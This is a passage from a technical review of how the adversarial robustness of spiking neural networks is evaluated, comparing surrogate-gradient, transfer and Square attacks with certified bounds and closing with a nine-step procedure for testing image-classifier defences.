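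ASSG had a similar effect on the four training schemes that Wang and colleagues tested. Replacing the training surrogate with ASSG lowers the robust accuracy of their TRADES network from 33.8% to 20.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 15.8% to 10.8% on CIFAR-100. With sparsity regularisation, it falls from 39.6% to 23.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 17.3% to 12.3% on CIFAR-100. Every network loses about a third to a half of its apparent robustness, but the order of the defences hardly changes. Sparsity regularisation stays first and standard adversarial training last, and only RAT and TRADES swap places on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, sparsity regularisation's lead over standard adversarial training shrinks from 14.7 to 11.4 points. The older evaluations therefore overstated the robustness of these networks but often ranked the defences correctly.

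Xu and colleagues also attacked two networks trained with sparsity regularisation, but only with each paired with a DM network. MDSE fooled both networks in these pairs on 27.6% and 25.8% of images, and the results don't separate each network's contribution.

Networks trained with the same defence can differ greatly in robustness. Özdenizci and Legenstein trained a TRADES network from scratch, and its accuracy was only 6.7% under the 20-step PGD ensemble and 4.7% under the Auto-PGD ensemble. It was much less robust than Wang and colleagues' version, probably in part because it was trained with a perturbation budget of 2/255, a quarter of what they used.

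### Why adversarial training may learn from weak examples

Adversarial training lowers the loss on the images that the inner attack finds, which may not be the worst permitted ones. Training can reduce this loss by removing adversarial examples or by making them harder for the attack to find, for instance by moving membrane potentials to where the training surrogate points the wrong way. The training loss alone doesn't show which of these has happened.

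Özdenizci and Legenstein argue that the second effect occurs and leaves networks biased towards the surrogate they were trained with. Their experiments on CIFAR-10 suggest that adversarial training inside an SNN adds little, but don't test the mechanism directly. The table gives accuracy under the 20-step PGD ensemble at 8/255.

| Starting weights | Training as an SNN | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
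| Random | TRADES | 6.7% |
| Undefended conventional network | TRADES | 0.7% |
| Adversarially trained conventional network | Clean images only | 10.0% |
| Adversarially trained conventional network | TRADES | 13.2% |

The spiking network in the third row was not trained on adversarial examples, but it is more robust than the SNN trained adversarially from scratch. Its robustness comes from a conventional network trained with exact gradients. The network in the last row reached 13.0% robust accuracy after two epochs of adversarial fine-tuning. Another 58 epochs raised this only to 13.2%, although clean accuracy rose from 89.2% to 92.1%.

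Besides having exact gradients, the conventional network trained against ten steps of PGD, while the SNN trained against a single step, so the number of steps may matter as much as the surrogate. A fair test would give both networks the same number of steps.

Stronger inner attacks make SNN training slow. SNN-RAT takes about 23 hours to train a VGG-11 with single-step examples. If an attack step takes about as long as a weight update, ten steps would multiply the time by 5.5, to more than five days, and ten steps with each of the 19 gradients would take about three months. Another obstacle is instability, which Özdenizci and Legenstein found when they fine-tuned their SNNs with larger perturbations.

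They instead trained the conventional network against a stronger attack, of size 8/255, and gave robustness more weight during fine-tuning. This raised the SNN's robust accuracy to 26.9%. Schmolli and colleagues did the same for an SNN with 90% of its connections removed, raising its accuracy under attack from 26.1% to 40.0% while its clean accuracy fell from 89.5% to 83.2%.

The networks in Wang and colleagues' study were trained against perturbations of 8/255, but ASSG still found many adversarial examples that the training surrogate missed. Wang and colleagues call for better ways to generate training examples. The obvious next experiment is to use ASSG or a small ensemble of surrogates in the inner loop. The resulting network should then be compared with the original under a surrogate that was not used to train either one, since the new training might make ASSG's gradients misleading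 as well.

### Transfer attacks and Square Attack

A transfer attack computes adversarial examples on one network and tries them on another, so the target's surrogate doesn't matter. A white-box attack uses the target's weights, so it should succeed more often than a transfer attack. If it doesn't, its gradients are poor.

By this test, the training surrogate fails on all three of Özdenizci and Legenstein's converted CIFAR-10 networks. Adversarial examples from the conventional source network lower the TRADES network's accuracy to 38.2%, while white-box PGD with the training surrogate lowers it only to 62.0%. The corresponding accuracies are 29.8% and 37.4% for the second network, and 32.3% and 49.9% for the third. The white-box ensemble lowers accuracy more than any transfer attack they tried.

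A failed transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness, because the result depends heavily on the source model. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, a spiking SEW ResNet misclassified only 15.2% of the examples made on a conventional ResNet and 8.1% of those made on a large vision transformer, although white-box attacks with the arctangent surrogate succeeded against the same network 92.0% of the time. By contrast, spiking networks converted from conventional ones misclassified up to 99.1% of the examples made on a conventional network of the same architecture.

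Square Attack needs no source network, but it can also miss false robustness. The converted network with standard adversarial training keeps 50.2% accuracy under Square Attack, compared with 37.4% under PGD with the training surrogate. An evaluator who used only Square Attack as a check would therefore have found nothing wrong, although transfer from the source network shows that the gradient is poor. On Lun and colleagues' adversarially trained network, Square Attack was stronger than PGD with the training surrogate and so revealed the problem.

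### Certified bounds

A certificate can prove that an image is safe, whereas attacks can only prove that it is vulnerable. Certification follows the whole range of permitted inputs through the forward pass and checks whether any of them could change the result, so it needs no gradient.

For example, the three-pixel neuron from the first section has a weighted input of 0.6, and a change of $\varepsilon$ in every pixel can shift this by at most $2.5\,\varepsilon$. The table gives the possible range of its membrane potential.

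| Time step | Budget 2/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.580 to 0.620, no spike | 0.522 to 0.678, no spike |
| 2 | 0.871 to 0.929, no spike | 0.782 to 1.018, undecided |
| 3 | 1.016 to 1.084, spike | depends on step 2 |
| 4 | 0.580 to 0.620, no spike | depends on steps 2 and 3 |

At 2/255, every permitted image gives the same spikes, so no attack can succeed, whichever surrogate it uses. At 8/255, the range in the second step includes the threshold, so the certificate fails. An adversarial example exists in this case, but a certificate can also fail when there is none. Each undecided spike widens the ranges in later time steps and layers, so the bounds can soon become too loose to be useful in a deep network.

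*Toward Robust Spiking Neural Network Against Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) adapts certification methods from conventional networks to SNNs and applies them to variants of the MNIST handwritten-digit dataset. A network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under the strongest attack. For the larger networks discussed here, attacks give only the upper limit.

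### A test procedure

An evaluator can guard against the known failures as follows.

1. Attack with the training surrogate as a baseline, then with triangular or rectangular surrogates whose widths span at least a factor of ten. The widths that broke SNN-RAT barely affected some of the converted networks.
2. Repeat the better attacks with a lower surrogate or without the reset path. Lowering the exponential surrogate strengthened the attack in all 15 comparisons.
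3. Add a rate-based gradient and an adaptive surrogate. BPTR was the best single gradient against the converted TRADES network, and on a parallel-neuron network ASSG broke almost all the images that had survived the training surrogate.
4. Count an image as broken if any attack succeeds, and publish the result for each surrogate as well. The pooled figure is the better estimate of robustness, and the separate ones show whether it depends on a single lucky choice.
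5. Continue the attack until the loss and success rate level off. The lead of threshold guarding over sparsity regularisation almost disappeared between 7 and 40 steps.
6. If the encoding is random, average the gradient over more draws until the result stops changing, and run plain PGD alongside Auto-PGD. With random rounding, Auto-PGD was the weaker of the two.
7. Increase the budget until nearly every image fails. On one VGG-16, a larger budget hardly helped the fast sigmoid, although adversarial examples existed for almost every image.
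8. Run Square Attack and a transfer attack from the most closely related network available. If either breaks images that the white-box attacks missed, add those images to the count. If either has a higher success rate than the white-box attacks, go back to the first step and look for a better surrogate.
9. Put as much effort into attacking the conventional network or rival defence used for comparison. Stronger attacks on both sides reversed the apparent advantage of the converted SNNs.
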